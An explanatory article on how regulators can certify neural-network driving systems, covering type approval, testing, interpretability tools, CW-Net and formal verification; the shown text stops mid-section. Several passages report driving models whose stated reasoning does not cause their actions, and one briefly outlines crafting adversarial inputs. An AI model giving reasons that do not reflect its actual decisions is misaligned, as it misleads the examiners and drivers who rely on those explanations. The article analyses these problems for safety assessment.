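# Certifying learned driving systems: what inspection, testing and field data can show a regulator

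## What does it mean to certify a learned driving system?

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that together perform the whole task of driving a vehicle, within stated conditions and without a human watching the road. Robotaxis are the most familiar example. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports International Energy Agency figures showing that robotaxi fleets in China and the United States more than doubled in 2025, to about 8,000 vehicles. Certifying an ADS normally means that someone other than its maker states, based on evidence, that it meets a safety standard. Authorities have long certified brakes and lamps this way. Driving systems are harder to certify because the behaviour of many newer ones comes wholly or largely from neural networks trained on data, and these networks contain no list of driving rules for an official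 to read.

### The driving task and its limits

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, divides driving into subtasks. The system has to steer, accelerate and brake. It also has to watch its surroundings, recognise and classify what is there, respond to it, plan manoeuvres and signal to other road users. It does not have to choose the destination. Some of this happens within milliseconds, such as braking for a sudden hazard, and some over seconds, such as judging whether a gap is large enough.

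An ADS performs all of this only inside its operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which its maker designed it. *China makes significant progress toward commercial application of autonomous driving*, from People's Daily Online, describes a Chinese pilot programme in which a sedan from the carmaker BAIC may drive itself in Beijing at up to 80 km/h. The car must stay within a single lane on designated highways and urban expressways, and the network connection and satellite positioning must be stable. Evidence that the car is safe under those conditions is almost no evidence that it would be safe on a village street in snow.

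The BAIC car is close to driver assistance, since its driver may look away briefly but has to take over when prompted. In driver assistance, the system steers and brakes while a human supervises throughout and remains responsible. Approval rules treat the two separately, and a recital on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, cites a separate UN regulation, No. 171, for driver control assistance systems. The distinction matters to an examiner because a human is supposed to notice and brake if an assistance system misses a pedestrian, while there may be nobody else to do so if an ADS misses one.

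### What training leaves behind

A neural network is, roughly, a very large formula with adjustable numbers called weights. To build a pedestrian detector, people label many images to show where there are pedestrians and where there are none. The network predicts where the pedestrians are in each image, and a training program measures the error and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. After many repetitions the predictions become good, although nobody has written down what a pedestrian is. A network that plans a path can learn in a similar way from recordings of human driving, with the path the human took as the label.

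A driving system's design determines how much of its processing an outsider can read afterwards. In a modular system, separate parts pass intermediate results to one another. For example, one part detects a cyclist 14 metres ahead, another predicts that she will move left, and a third plans a path around her. An examiner can compare each result with the scene and, after a crash, look for the part that went wrong. An end-to-end system is a single network, trained as a whole, that turns sensor data into a driving path or into steering and braking commands. Its intermediate results are only unlabelled numbers.

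The difference between modular and end-to-end systems is easy to exaggerate, because the parts of a modular system may be trained networks too. An examiner can then read what the detector reported but not why. Still, the European regulation of 2022 suits modular systems better. Its list of subtasks resembles the parts of a modular design, and the manufacturer has to submit a functional architecture and an outline of the software, for instance as a block diagram. An accurate diagram of an end-to-end system might consist mainly of one large block.

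### A brake and a pedestrian detector

A rule for brakes can consist of one test, which measures the distance a car needs to stop from a given speed, and one threshold for that distance. Two laboratories that follow the procedure should reach the same verdict, and neither needs to know how the brake works. Regulators have largely abandoned this approach for driving systems. *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), from the law firm Sidley, notes that the UN's draft rules rely on a safety case, a structured argument from the developer that the system is safe enough, rather than a "single, bright-line performance metric."

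ISO 26262, the car industry's main standard for the safety of electronics, assumes that engineers first write a complete specification of what a component must do and then verify the component against it. But Salay and colleagues (2017), in *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, concluded that the task of recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". Any definition by height, outline or gait will leave out somebody, such as a child in a costume or a man carrying a door.

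Salay and Czarnecki (2018) argue in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* that a set of labelled training images is not a specification. A specification covers a whole, possibly infinite, class of cases, including ones nobody has met yet, whereas a training set covers only the examples it contains. Dangerous situations are rare, so even a representative training set may hold few of them, and road conditions can drift away from those in the set. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) explains that if nobody can fully specify perception, its verification and testing will also be incomplete.

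Engineers can still write partial specifications. Salay and colleagues suggest that a rule such as "a pedestrian is less than nine feet tall" can filter out some false detections, and that disagreement between two detectors trained on different data can reveal a failure. But such a filter catches only particular errors, and it does not let an examiner check the detector against a complete written specification.

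### The orange shirt

Philip Koopman, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, illustrated the problem in IEEE Spectrum's 2016 article *Why AI Makes It Hard to Prove That Self-Driving Cars Are Safe*. Suppose a developer teaches a car to avoid pedestrians, and the people playing pedestrians all wear orange safety shirts. The network may learn to recognise heads, arms and legs, but it may also learn to recognise orange shirts.

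Suppose the pedestrians in both the training images and the examiner's test all wear orange shirts. A network that has learned to recognise the human body and one that has learned to recognise the shirt will give the same answers, and both will get full marks. The score therefore gives the examiner no evidence of which one the network has learned, and adding a million more images of the same sort would not help. The two networks' answers will differ only when someone steps off the kerb wearing something else, such as a grey coat.

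An examiner who suspects that the network is relying on the shirt can check in an afternoon by changing the clothes, but he has to suspect it first. Koopman's other example is a network trained in summer that doesn't encounter a hat until autumn, and he thought there was no limit to what a network might have picked up in this way. A system can behave correctly in a test for a reason that doesn't hold outside it, and the test result may not show this.

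A case like the orange shirt has since turned up on a test track, though in driver assistance. The US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) ran three 2023 car models at 25 mph towards an adult dummy crossing in the dark, varying the dummy's clothes and the street lighting. In the institute's standard test, the dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers. IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors* (2025) reports that the Honda CR-V and the Mazda CX-5 did not slow down at all when the dummy had reflective strips on its limbs, in a pattern like that on road workers' clothing. The CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating, the second-best, in the institute's night-time evaluation. The Subaru Forester stopped in time in all but one of its trials.

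Some of the results are odd in a way that brake test results are not. When the dummy wore white, the CR-V shed 95% of its speed under moderate street lighting but only 62% when the lighting was twice as strong. The institute does not know why the two cars struggled with the strips, and it does not say whether their detectors are trained networks, so the results do not prove that a network learned the wrong thing. They do show that a car that scores well with a dummy in one set of clothes may not score well when the clothes change. AASHTO Journal's *AAA: Pedestrian Safety Systems for Vehicles Improving* reports that clothing also affected results in tests by the American motoring association AAA, where high-visibility clothing sometimes improved avoidance at night and sometimes led to a complete loss of detection.

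### Who certifies

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer may sell it. The manufacturer submits a file that describes the system and the evidence for its safety. The authority or a technical service, which is a testing organisation designated by the authority, then assesses the system. If the authority is satisfied with the result, it issues a certificate. The certificate covers the type, meaning all vehicles that share the same essential design. Under the EU's 2022 regulation, a software identification number links the approval to the software it covers.

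Countries that belong to a 1958 UN agreement recognise one another's approvals, so a car that passes in one of them can be sold in the others without further checks, as The Korea Herald explains. Dozens of governments may therefore rely on the judgement of a single technical service.

Under self-certification in the United States, the manufacturer declares that its vehicles comply with the federal safety standards, and no authority approves the type before sale. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) can test and investigate afterwards, and can force a recall. It has also been working out what compliance means for a vehicle without a driver. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) evaluated how 81 federal standards apply to new vehicle designs, particularly those with an ADS. An American investigator assessing a system after a crash faces the same problem of evidence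 as a European examiner assessing it before sale, because both have to judge the same networks.

### What there is to examine

An examiner can look at the driving, the model or the developer's process. In the orange shirt example, someone who examines the driving tests the car on a track, on the road or in a simulator, changes the dummy's clothes, and records whether the car brakes. Someone who examines the model studies the network's weights and internal activity to try to find out whether it responds to limbs or to orange cloth. Someone who examines the process asks the developer who collected the training images, in which seasons, and whether anybody checked what the people in them were wearing.

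Each approach has an obvious weakness. Testing the system's driving misses whatever the tester did not think of. Inspecting the model helps only if somebody can interpret it, and Koopman's view in 2016 was that an inspector finds statistical numbers and a black box. A careful developer can still produce a faulty network.

Koopman wanted carmakers to explain to an independent agency which features their algorithms use, how representative their data are, and why their simulations fit the places where the car will drive. He did not accept trade secrets as a reason to refuse, because engineers who check aircraft from inside the manufacturers routinely sign non-disclosure agreements.

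The industry was asking the same question in October 2017, when a speaker at GTC Europe, the chipmaker Nvidia's conference, discussed how to get regulatory approval for an AI-based car. According to the journalist Ian Cutress's live notes, *GTC Europe Live Blog* (Cutress, 2017), the options were to validate systems on big data sets, build simulations and variations from real-world recordings, test the AI on subclasses of situations, or analyse the network itself: "are the neurons weighted correctly and how do we test".

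Checking directly that the neurons work correctly is difficult because "correctly" has no clear standard here. A mechanic can check whether a bolt is tight because a manual gives the right torque, but no manual gives the right value for a weight. Networks with quite different weights can drive equally well, and a weight is right or wrong only because of its effect on what the whole network does. Checking the neurons therefore requires some account of what the network should compute, which is the same specification that was missing before.

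In 2017, an audience member said that AI was so far "not certifiable" under ISO 26262. The reply was that the standard would evolve, and that each AI might have to run through a set of data, "almost like a driving test". The comparison was popular, and EMSNow's *Two European Research Groups Launch Certification Systems for AI* describes a plan for something like a theory exam followed by a practical test. It also quotes a project expert admitting that "nobody knows how the process actually works".

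The human driving test is a weaker model for certifying a learned driving system than it looks. A human candidate drives for less than an hour, which is enough because the examiner already knows a great deal about people. The examiner does not check whether the candidate can recognise a pedestrian in a hat, since anyone who recognises pedestrians at all can do that. The same assumption is not justified for a trained network, so its test would have to establish what an examiner can take for granted about a person.

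### What "safe" may mean

A certificate also needs a standard, and regulators and engineers use different ones. The European Commission's 2022 regulation requires freedom from "unreasonable risk", which it defines as a greater overall risk to occupants and other road users than they would face with a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the ODD. The definition doesn't specify who is driving that vehicle. The Commission amended the regulation in March 2026 through *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), and a recital on Europalov, a Norwegian site that tracks EU law, mentions adapting several definitions, so the 2022 definition may have changed.

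The UN's new rules are more specific on this point. The January draft required an ADS both to be free from unreasonable risk and to perform at least as well as "a competent and careful human driver", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the rules in June 2026. The version for the 1958 agreement was still a draft when the United Nations (2026) sent it to member governments on 30 July, and it will not take effect if more than a fifth of them object within six months.

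Nobody has measured how this driver performs. A proposed amendment to the guidance for the rules, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, treats the driver as a general concept and leaves manufacturers to explain how they define and apply it. They may use data on a population of real drivers or a description of how a good driver behaves, and neither approach is preferred in advance. Two manufacturers could therefore claim to meet the same standard using rather different benchmarks.

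Being better than the average driver is a lower standard, which suits people who count crashes per mile, as the speaker in 2017 did. The average includes people who drive drunk, exhausted or while reading their phones. If, for illustration, a tenth of all driving caused half of all crashes, the other nine tenths would have a crash rate of 0.5 / 0.9, or about 56% of the average. A system with a crash rate at 80% of the average would then be safer than the average driver, but its crash rate would still be over 40% higher than that of the safer nine tenths.

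An average can also hide a particular failure. Earlier research by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety found that automatic braking for pedestrians cuts pedestrian crashes by 27% overall but makes almost no difference on dark roads, where most fatal pedestrian crashes happen. A learned driving system could likewise have a good record per mile and still hit road workers in reflective strips whom a careful human would have seen. Whether that system counts as safe depends on whether the standard applies to its overall crash record or to how it handles each situation. The choice of standard also affects what evidence a regulator must ask for. Measuring the overall record requires a great deal of driving, while comparing the system with a careful driver requires situations where it is possible to say what that driver would have done.

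Under any of these standards, an authority that signs a certificate must be able to say what it examined and why that was enough. It can examine the driving, the model or the developer's process. Which of these examinations could justify the certificate?

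## What can an examiner learn by looking inside the network?

The numbers inside a network have no labels, so researchers have developed methods that turn them into something a person can read, such as a coloured image, a named concept or an English sentence.

A readable explanation may still be wrong. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects the process that produced the decision. They usually test this by changing the supposed cause and checking whether the action changes too. If the car supposedly stopped for a pedestrian, it should drive on when the pedestrian is removed from the image.

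### Saliency maps

A saliency map shows which parts of an image mattered most to one of the network's outputs, such as a steering angle. In the simplest version, a program calculates how much the output would change if each pixel became slightly brighter or darker, and colours the pixels accordingly. Other versions work backwards from the output through the network's layers. At each layer, they assign every neuron, one of the network's small computing units, a share of the output in proportion to its contribution.

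The map shows where in the image the network detected something, but not what it detected. In Koopman's example of the orange shirts, a network that recognises bodies and one that recognises shirts could both produce a bright patch on the pedestrian's torso, and an examiner might well find the patch reassuring in either case.

Some maps don't even show reliably where the network found something. An early check, from the late 2010s, was to replace a network's trained weights with random ones and draw the map again. If the map hardly changes, it depends very little on what the network learned. Some popular methods failed this check.

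In *Driving the Wrong Way*, Motzkus and Bernhard (2026) studied two end-to-end driving planners, GTRS and iPad, which score a set of candidate paths and choose the best one. In heat maps of what influenced GTRS's choice, the way it processes its wide camera image tended to concentrate credit in the middle of the picture, possibly hiding the real signal. This error is hard to notice because the middle of the picture usually shows the road ahead, where a sensible driver would be looking anyway. Heat maps are also bad at showing things that have no particular location in the image, such as the weather.

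A sensitivity map that shows no response to an input can be more informative than one that shows a strong response. In iPad, the output had no measurable sensitivity to the rear camera, and removing that camera did not change the internal features the researchers tracked. An examiner could fairly conclude that the planner did not use its rear camera on those data, even if the manufacturer's block diagram shows the camera as an input.

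### Probes

A probe tests whether the network's internal activity contains information about a particular property of a scene, such as whether the car is turning left. The researcher runs the network on many scenes, records the activity, and labels each scene for that property. A second, very simple model then learns to predict the label from the recorded activity. If it predicts well on new scenes, the activity contains that information.

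Motzkus and Bernhard used probes to look for the car's speed, its acceleration and its driving command (left, straight on or right). Frames from the same drive look alike, so a probe could do well by recognising the drive. To prevent this, they kept entire drives out of the probe's training data, and they deducted points if the activity made it easy to tell which scenario a frame came from. The version they later used scored 0.91, where 1 would be perfect. However, speed and driving command are among the planner's inputs, so it isn't surprising to find them inside. It would be more interesting to know whether a planner represents a child who is about to run into the road, but testing this would first require collecting and labelling many such scenes.

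Even a perfect probe doesn't show that the network uses the information, just as a company may keep its customers' birthdays on file and never look at them. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since it may be in a form that the simple model can't read. To find out whether the network uses something, the examiner has to interfere with the network.

### Sparse features and interventions

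Single neurons are hard to interpret because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites the planner's activity as a combination of simpler features. If x is the list of numbers inside the planner, the autoencoder learns a dictionary D of features and, for each scene, computes a list z of how strongly each feature is present, so that x ≈ Dz. Most entries in z have to be zero, so only some features are active in any scene.

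The autoencoder that Motzkus and Bernhard chose for GTRS had 256 features, with at most 64 active at once. A person names a feature by looking at the scenes that activate it most. One feature responded to yellow road markings at left turns, and several responded to a car ahead, differing in their sensitivity to its distance, type and colour.

The researcher can then set one feature to its average value, leave the others alone, and measure how much the planner's scores change. GTRS gives each path separate scores for avoiding collisions, staying on the drivable area, obeying traffic lights and so on. The features for a car ahead affected all of these scores, including the one for traffic lights. Motzkus and Bernhard suggest that the planner had learned to treat a car close in front as a sign of a junction or a light, because the two often occur together.

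An examiner can use a finding like this to design a test that might not have occurred to anyone, in which the planner approaches a red light with no car waiting at it. The finding doesn't show whether the planner would run the light, so someone would have to carry out the test.

In another experiment, the researchers switched off three features that seemed to lower several scores. On NAVSIM, a benchmark made from recorded drives, the overall score rose from 0.496 to 0.593. The score for avoiding at-fault collisions rose from 0.918 to 0.972, but the score for making progress fell from 0.638 to 0.538, so the planner became safer partly by driving more cautiously. This is good evidence that the three features influenced the driving, but much weaker evidence that anyone understands what they represent, since switching off a component can help for reasons nobody has identified.

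The method also changes the planner it measures. GTRS scored 0.524 without the autoencoder and 0.496 with it inserted and nothing switched off. The autoencoder reproduced 99.5% of the variation in the planner's internal activity, but the missing 0.5% evidently affected the score. An examiner who relied on this method would be studying a slightly worse version of the planner than the one they were certifying.

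Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to give every feature a clear meaning, so the examiner also would not get a complete list of what the planner has learned. Things the planner overlooks are especially hard to find. GTRS's traffic-light score is at its maximum when there is no light in the scene. If the planner failed to notice a red light, it would presumably give the same high score, and the examiner would have no strong signal to trace.

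### Reasons in words

Some newer driving models, called vision-language-action models, produce text as well as a path for the car. Given camera images and the car's recent motion, such a model might output "slowing for the cyclist on the right" along with a path on which the car slows down. This kind of explanation is convenient for an examiner because it needs no interpretation.

An examiner can test whether a model's stated reasoning affects its driving by changing the reasoning and checking whether the planned path changes. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) gave driving models contradictory reasons for the same scene, which called for emergency braking, a turn or hard acceleration. The paths were nearly identical as long as the model had either the camera images or the car's recent motion. The paper concludes that these models produce their reasoning alongside the path, and that the path doesn't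 depend on it.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports tests in which the model received falsified background information as text. GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, correctly reasoned that the car was in a lane moving straight, but then planned a path that followed the false information. The plan can hardly have come from the reasoning.

An examiner can also change the scene and let the model generate new reasoning. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) describes a test that takes the object named in the model's reasoning out of the image. If the stated reason for slowing was a cyclist, and the model slows just as much without one, the cyclist was probably not the reason. *Seeing Is Not Steering* (2026) cites work on Nvidia's driving model Alpamayo-R1 in which small changes to the image altered the car's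 actions, sometimes enough to cause a collision, while the stated reasons stayed the same.

The result for Alpamayo-R1 is striking because, as *Commit2Drive* (2026) explains, its developers had rewarded it during training for consistency between its reasoning and its actions. A model can be consistent without being faithful, because it can learn to write reasoning that fits the path but has no influence on it. Developers can also try to train for faithfulness itself. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) describes training on about 100,000 driving scenarios with a reward that comes partly from a separate critic, which scores how faithful the reasoning is. An examiner assessing a model trained this way would also have to check the critic.

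On this evidence, an examiner should not accept a model's stated reasons as the causes of its actions unless the developer can show that changing those reasons changes the path.

### A planner that must use its own explanation

The problem with all of these explanations is that the network can drive without them. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2026) tried to solve this by building the explanation into the planner. They work mainly at MIT and the robotaxi developer Motional, and they call their method the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net).

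The researchers started with a planner that had learned from 80 hours of expert human driving. It receives a list of objects from the car's perception system and computes a reward for each of 146 candidate paths. The reward is a number that is higher the more the path resembles what a human would do, and the car follows the path with the highest reward.

The researchers replaced the last layer, which computed the reward, with two new parts. The first is a classifier that gives each path a set of values for concepts such as "approaching stopped vehicle", "close to another vehicle" and "close to cyclist". The second computes the reward only from these concept values. The researchers trained the two parts together, so that the classifier would match human labels and the reward would favour the same paths as the original planner. They left the rest of the network as it was. They trained one version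 on 500,000 labelled scenarios with 8 concepts, and another on 3 million with 10.

The new planner drove about as well as the old one, differing by less than 1% on every measure in simulation. Kenny and colleagues call the explanations causally faithful because the final decision depends only on the concept values.

The concept labels were much less accurate. On scenarios held back from training, the average precision was 23%, so when the classifier reported a concept, the concept applied in fewer than one case in four. The classifier found 77% of the cases in which a concept applied. Results varied greatly between concepts. On the F1 score, which combines these two measures and has a maximum of 1, driving slowly reached 0.82, while "close to cyclist" was near zero. MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes* says that the large dataset lets CW-Net identify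 concepts "accurately in a wide range of settings", which is hard to reconcile with these figures.

The concept values are "causally faithful" in the sense that they cause the planner's decision, but it doesn't follow that their names describe what they represent. With only eight or ten values per path, the new planner chose among 146 paths almost exactly as the original did, even though most of its positive reports were wrong. The values therefore probably carry more information than their names suggest. For example, a value of 0.62 instead of 0.61 might decide between two paths, and the label "close to another vehicle" would not explain the difference.

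CW-Net also explains only the planner, which receives a list of objects that the perception system has already classified as pedestrians or something else. An examiner therefore couldn't use CW-Net to find out whether the perception system had learned to recognise people or orange shirts.

### The stop beside the traffic cone

Kenny and colleagues installed CW-Net in a real car and ran it on a private track, with a safety driver at the wheel and the concept values on a display. They did not plan the surprising events. At one spot, the car reliably stopped next to a traffic cone. The driver reasonably assumed the cone was the reason, as an examiner watching from the kerb probably would have.

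The display suggested a different explanation, because the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" peaked shortly before the car stopped, although there was no vehicle ahead. To decide between the two explanations, the team removed the cone and repeated the run. The car stopped in the same place. On a measure where identical curves are zero apart, the concept curves from the two runs were 7.37 apart and the speed curves 1.6, compared with an average of more than 200 for randomly chosen events.

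The test shows that the car did not need the cone in order to stop. It is weaker evidence that the phantom vehicle caused the stop, because any explanation that leaves out the cone predicts the same result. The evidence linking the concept to the stop comes mainly from the system's design, in which the planner's choice depends on the concept values. A more direct test would hold the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" low and check whether the car drives on.

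It is also unclear why the value rose. Something at that spot led the network to treat the scene like training scenes that contained a stopped vehicle. It could have been the shape of the road or a faulty detection, and the concept display can't distinguish between them. An engineer now knows to look for a false vehicle rather than investigate the cone, which may save days of work. But an examiner has learned little about where else the car will stop for no reason.

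### Help for drivers and help for examiners

The track tests with a cyclist are better evidence for inspection. The car stopped safely every time, but the value for "close to cyclist" stayed below 1%. The driver noticed this and started the later tests at lower speeds. A later analysis found that the perception system had detected the cyclist, but that nobody had configured the planner to receive information about cyclists. The planner had chosen paths that would have hit the cyclist, and a separate emergency system had braked each time.

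An examiner who looked only at the driving would have passed this car. The low reading was a reason to doubt the car, but it wasn't enough to identify the fault. This classifier was almost unable to report cyclists, so a low reading might have meant that the planner was ignoring the cyclist or only that the label was useless. Kenny and colleagues argue that a badly recognised concept is often useful because it may point to a weakness in the planner. It did here, but an examiner could also have found the fault by asking for a list of the planner's inputs.

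There is fairly good evidence that explanations help drivers and developers understand the car's behaviour. In an online study using recordings from the track, explanations improved 8 out of 9 Motional staff members' and 27 out of 30 other participants' understanding of why the car had acted as it did. A second study compared 51 people who saw the concept values with 48 who saw only information about speed and steering. In surprising situations, the first group was much better at saying what the car was responding to and why, and moderately better at predicting what it would do next. In ordinary situations, the groups did not differ significantly.

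The clips for the second study came from public roads in Las Vegas, where a human drove the car while CW-Net ran in the background. The researchers chose moments when the human's driving resembled the surprising behaviour they had seen on the track. They found no cyclists in the new recordings, so they used pedestrians instead. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), Motional's account by one of the paper's senior researchers, mentions the Las Vegas roads but not that a human was driving. It also claims that whenever the car brakes, a concept triggered the braking. The cyclist tests contradict this, because the emergency system did the braking.

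These studies measured what people understood, but certification needs evidence about what the car does. The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars* notes that nobody has established whether CW-Net reduces crashes. The benefit the researchers found depends on a person who watches the display and can take over, and a robotaxi has no such person. Kenny and colleagues consider live explanations better suited to driver assistance, though they also see a use for CW-Net in debugging fully autonomous cars.

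### From one decision to the next

A certificate covers driving that hasn't happened yet. If inspection is to support it, an explanation of past decisions has to reveal something about future ones. In the case of the phantom vehicle, the argument would have to run roughly as follows:

1. In this scene, the car stopped because the value for "approaching stopped vehicle" was high.
2. Whenever that value is high, the car will stop.
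3. The examiner knows in which scenes the value will be high.
4. Therefore, the examiner knows in which scenes the car will stop for this reason.

The design of CW-Net supports the claim about this stop. The general link between a high value and stopping is plausible, since the car tended to slow down when the value rose above 0.5. An examiner could investigate the link quite thoroughly, because the last part of the planner has only a few inputs.

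The argument fails because the examiner does not know in which scenes the value will be high. The researchers deliberately left the part of the network that computes it unchanged, so that part is still a black box. On the track, it produced a high value for a stopped vehicle when there was none. The labels don't help, because they describe what the value is supposed to mean, not what makes it rise.

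The examiner could try to fill the gap by running the network on thousands of labelled scenes and counting how often the value is wrong. That would be worth doing, but it would be testing rather than inspection, and it would support conclusions only about scenes like those in the sample. To cover every scene in a stated set, the examiner would need a mathematical proof, which is a separate method with its own difficulties.

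In other fields, explanations support predictions. An engineer who can explain a brake in terms of pressure and friction can predict how it will behave at an untested speed, because the same physics applies. There is no comparable theory of when a trained network will mistake an empty road for one with a stopped vehicle on it. Until there is, explaining why a car stopped on one occasion does little to help an examiner predict when it will stop on others.

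Inspection is much better at revealing faults than at ruling them out. One well-understood case may be enough to show that a planner does not take account of cyclists, but no number of stops that an examiner can explain shows that it always will. Inspection can therefore give an authority a good reason to refuse a certificate or to demand a particular test. Finding nothing wrong is weak evidence that nothing is wrong, and an examiner with full access to the weights may still miss behaviour that somebody has deliberately hidden.

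### Rule-checking layers

Some firms instead leave the network opaque and put a readable layer around it. The network proposes a path, and a conventional program checks it against written rules, such as keeping a minimum distance from other vehicles. If the path breaks a rule, the program rejects it or brakes. *Commit2Drive* notes that when driving models have guaranteed constraints, these come mainly from rule-based parts outside the planner. According to *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (2025), developers often use learned methods for higher-level decisions such as choosing a manoeuvre, with more predictable conventional methods underneath as a safeguard.

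An examiner can read such a layer's written rules, check that the program applies them correctly, and argue about whether a minimum distance is large enough. Firms that sell these layers as a "white box" benefit if people apply the term to the whole system, but it describes only the layer that checks the network's proposed paths. An examiner can't learn from the layer's rules why the network proposed a path or how often it will propose a bad one.

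The checker also depends on the perception system, which is usually a trained network. A rule about keeping a distance from pedestrians applies only to pedestrians that this system has detected. If the system misses a person in reflective clothing, the checker will approve a path that hits them, even though the checker's own logic is fully readable.

In *Mosaic*, Le Large, Steiner and colleagues (2026) measured how much a checker can help by combining a rule-based planner with a learned one and adding a central verification step. Each planner caused 25 at-fault collisions on its own, and the combined system caused 16. The 36% reduction is worthwhile, but more than half of the collisions remained.

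In the cyclist tests on Motional's track, the emergency system prevented every collision, but it also hid the dangerous paths the planner was choosing. A car that relies on its emergency system for every cyclist has only one layer of protection, although its design appears to have two. An examiner should therefore record how often the emergency system intervenes as well as whether the car stops.

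### Should regulators require explanations?

Tomov suggests that technology like CW-Net could become "a requirement" as regulators ask for more transparency. His employer helped develop CW-Net, so he isn't a neutral judge, but others have argued about the same question for other reasons.

Brad Templeton, who writes about self-driving cars for Forbes, objects that requiring explainability could exclude safer systems. If the system with the fewest crashes is a network that nobody can explain, keeping it off the road will lead to more deaths, and an explanation of why another system crashed will not help the people it killed.

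The results for CW-Net weaken this objection a little, since adding the explanations barely reduced driving performance. However, the planner was experimental. In simulation, it avoided collisions only 81% of the time when starting from a standstill, and the researchers compared the new version with that planner, not with the best available system. We therefore can't infer how much the same requirement would reduce the performance of a much better planner.

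Marco Sanchi argues that accountability requires explainability. When a car injures someone, the victim and the court need to know what went wrong and whether somebody should have prevented it. A low crash rate doesn't answer those questions, just as a surgeon's good record doesn't settle whether she made a mistake in a particular operation.

Sanchi's point is strong, but it supports requiring explanations only if they are faithful. An unfaithful explanation may be worse for accountability than none, because it can lead people to blame the wrong thing. If the car on the track had caused a rear-end collision, the driver would have testified in good faith that it had stopped for a cone. There are also other ways to ensure accountability. A law can hold a manufacturer responsible for a crash even if nobody can say which feature in the network was active at the time.

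The wording of a requirement would therefore matter. If a rule required only an explanation for each decision, a developer could comply by adding a model that writes plausible sentences, without making anyone safer. If it required explanations that pass a test in which someone changes the supposed cause, the driving models in *CausalDriveBench* would fail. Templeton's objection would then be strong, because some of the systems that failed might also be the best drivers.

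## Can a network's safety be proved mathematically?

Formal verification aims to prove mathematically that a network has a stated property for every input in a stated set, whereas running the network on a thousand images shows only how it behaves on those thousand. The proof uses the network's weights, but nobody has to interpret them, because the proof treats the network as one long calculation.

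*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) gives the problem in its usual form. Take a network f, a set of inputs and a set of unsafe outputs, and show that no input in the set produces an unsafe output. Researchers most often choose the inputs that lie close to one known input x:

For every x′ with |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε in each coordinate i, the output f(x′) lies in the allowed set A.

Suppose x is a photograph of a stop sign and ε is 2/255. Each pixel may then independently become up to two brightness steps lighter or darker. A contains the outputs in which "stop sign" has the highest score. A network is locally robust at x if its output stays in A for all of these changes.

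Researchers care about robustness because of adversarial inputs, which *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) describes as inputs that a network classifies correctly until an adversary changes them slightly. They are often easy to find for someone with access to the network's weights. A program calculates whether brightening each pixel in a photograph would raise the score of a wrong answer, brightens or darkens each one slightly to raise that score, and repeats. Each change may be too small to see, but the effects add up over many thousands of pixels. If the search fails, an adversarial input may still exist, and only a proof can rule it out.

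### Bounds and cases

A tiny network shows how such a proof works. Its inputs are x1, between 0.2 and 0.8, and x2, between 0 and 0.4. It computes a = x1 − x2. Two neurons each apply the ReLU function to a, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, so h1 = h2 = ReLU(a). The output is y = h1 − 0.5h2 + 0.1, and the property to prove is that y is always above zero.

Interval bounds, the method that needs the least computation, calculates a range of possible values at each step. The value a is between 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and 0.8 − 0 = 0.8, so each neuron is between 0 and 0.8. This gives y a lower bound of 0 − 0.4 + 0.1 = −0.3 and an upper bound of 0.8 − 0 + 0.1 = 0.9. The range [−0.3, 0.9] contains negative numbers, so the result is inconclusive. However, y can never be −0.3, because h1 would have to be 0 while h2 was 0.8, and the two are always equal. Interval bounds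 include this impossible case because they don't account for relationships between neurons.

Splitting the proof into cases by the sign of a solves the problem. If a is zero or more, both neurons output a, so y = 0.5a + 0.1, which is at least 0.1. If a is negative, both neurons output zero, so y is exactly 0.1. These two cases cover all of the infinitely many inputs, so y is always at least 0.1.

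One split was enough here because both neurons receive the same a. In general, each neuron whose sign the bounds don't determine needs its own split, so n such neurons can produce 2ⁿ cases. Ten can produce 1,024 cases, and 300 can produce about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

The leading tools therefore try to get further before they split, by enclosing each ReLU between two straight lines. For a between −0.2 and 0.8, ReLU(a) is never above 0.8a + 0.16 and never below 0.4a. Using the lower line for h1 and the upper line for h2 gives

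y ≥ 0.4a − 0.5(0.8a + 0.16) + 0.1 = 0.02.

This proves the property without any split, although the bound is looser than the true minimum of 0.1. The proof also depends on choosing a good lower line. With 0 instead of 0.4a, the bound falls back to −0.3.

A method that relies only on such bounds is sound, meaning it never accepts a false property, but incomplete, meaning it sometimes can't decide whether a property holds. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, the tools that scale to large networks are usually of this kind.

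### Why no known method is always fast

Katz and colleagues proved that deciding whether some input violates a property of a ReLU network is NP-complete. Their proof turns a well-known type of puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. The task in 3-SAT is to find out whether some choice of true and false satisfies every condition in a list, with conditions such as "A or B or not C".

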